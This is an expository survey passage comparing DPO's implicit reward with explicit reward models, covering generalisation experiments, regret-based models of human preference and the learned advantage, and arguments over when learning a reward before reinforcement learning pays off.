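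### Tests of DPO's implicit reward

In theory, an explicit reward model and DPO can represent the same preferences. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues compared how well the two generalise from limited data. They trained both on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out examples and on five other datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

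On held-out examples from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate than DPO in 52% of the comparisons, so the two performed about equally well. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. DPO's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues continued training a DPO-trained model on new answers, ranked by either an explicit or an implicit reward. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

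Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more complicated pattern. They trained pairs of explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind ranked two answers correctly; guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
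| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed, but it did better than the explicit reward when the subject changed from chat to maths and code. Lin and colleagues tested mainly on chat, instructions and summaries, so the two sets of results are compatible. A developer can't assume that an explicit reward transfers better to every new kind of prompt.

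Razin and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to wording to how each model learns. An explicit reward model adds a layer that scores the network's internal representation of the answer. Two answers with the same meaning often have similar representations, so raising one's score usually raises the other's. DPO, which trains an implicit reward model, instead raises the probabilities of particular tokens, which can lower the probability of a paraphrase. In a controlled test, both kinds of model learned perfectly to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. On paraphrases of the same replies, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

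*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, also shows a gap. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for the best explicit model listed here, which was of similar size. The models were trained on different data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the paired experiments are.

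### Preferences that already contain values

Even an explicit reward model may learn something closer to a value function if people judge answers by their long-run consequences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine this possibility for short stretches of behaviour. Under the usual model, people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward, while under their alternative, people prefer the one with less regret, which is how much worse the behaviour is than optimal behaviour.

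Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. One agent takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts no preference. Most people would probably prefer the agent that moved closer. The regret model predicts this because the agent that moved away wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started.

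If regret explains people's preferences, the usual training method learns the advantage, although its designers call it a reward. Using the advantage as a reward does little harm if the environment stays the same, because the advantage is a shaped version of the true reward. In 100 simulated problems, agents even learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

Small errors in the learned advantage can still matter if the agent treats it as a reward and adds it up over time. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change comparisons between stretches of equal length, so preferences can't determine that constant. As with AIRL's rewards, a constant that is too high can make the agent loop forever, and one that is too low can make it stop too soon. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, Knox and colleagues tested whether it was better to plan with the learned advantage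 as a reward or to pick the highest-scoring action directly. The results differed in 75 runs, and the highest total score of any loop predicted which method would do better in 73 of them. When the comparisons included steps after the end of the task, this moved the errors closer to zero.

A language model can't loop back to an earlier state, because its text keeps growing. But a small error that adds reward to every token would still favour long answers. RLHF also usually treats each reply in a conversation as a separate task, without counting its effect on later replies. Knox and colleagues point out that picking the highest-scoring reply is correct if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already includes those effects. But that score would depend on how users normally respond, so it could become outdated if users changed. A true reward would avoid this dependence, but the model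 would have to plan the conversation.

### When learning a reward first is worth the planning

DPO skips the reinforcement learning stage, so developers need a reason to learn a reward first. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and direct training give the same result if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The reward model can't add information about preferences that wasn't in the data.

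In their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, however, learning a reward worked better. They trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model, using the same preferences and starting model. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new preference pair for DPO. Across different amounts of training data, this gave win rates about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than training directly on the original preferences, without any new human judgements.

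The experiments use DPO throughout, so a better optimiser can't explain reinforcement learning's advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second stage barely helped, so having more samples doesn't seem to explain it either. Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A learner can find a simple reward from fewer preferences, and planning then considers only policies that are optimal for such rewards. In their example of a maze, a few successful routes may be enough to learn what counts as success, but a policy needs the right direction in every cell.

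Two experiments tested this idea by making writing a summary and judging one closer in difficulty. When the summaries had only two words, the reward stage improved win rates by about one percentage point at most. It gave no improvement when the reward counted how many words appeared in the same order as in a human summary. Judging by that count requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Both results fit the explanation, although two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to improve.

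Viano and colleagues show that Q can be much simpler than the expert's policy, which is consistent with this account. In their examples, the policy was complicated because the expert chose among equally good actions in an elaborate way. A soft policy has no such arbitrary choices, because its probabilities follow directly from its advantages. Learning Q for a soft language model is therefore effectively learning the policy, and calling DPO's scores values does not make them simpler to learn.

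Razin and colleagues disagree that the difficulty of writing answers explains why implicit rewards rank them poorly. They trained an implicit reward model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly but couldn't produce a single correct route. A model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write them. The difficulty of writing may still explain why policies trained by DPO write worse answers.

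*Ultra-DPO* (November 2026) suggests that the better choice also depends on how far training moves the model from the reference model. As a model trained with DPO moved further away, it ranked held-out answers more accurately, but the answers it generated improved and then got worse. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the learned reward and the quality of the answers rose together over the range tested. But while both models were close to the reference, DPO produced better answers for the same KL divergence, without a planning stage.
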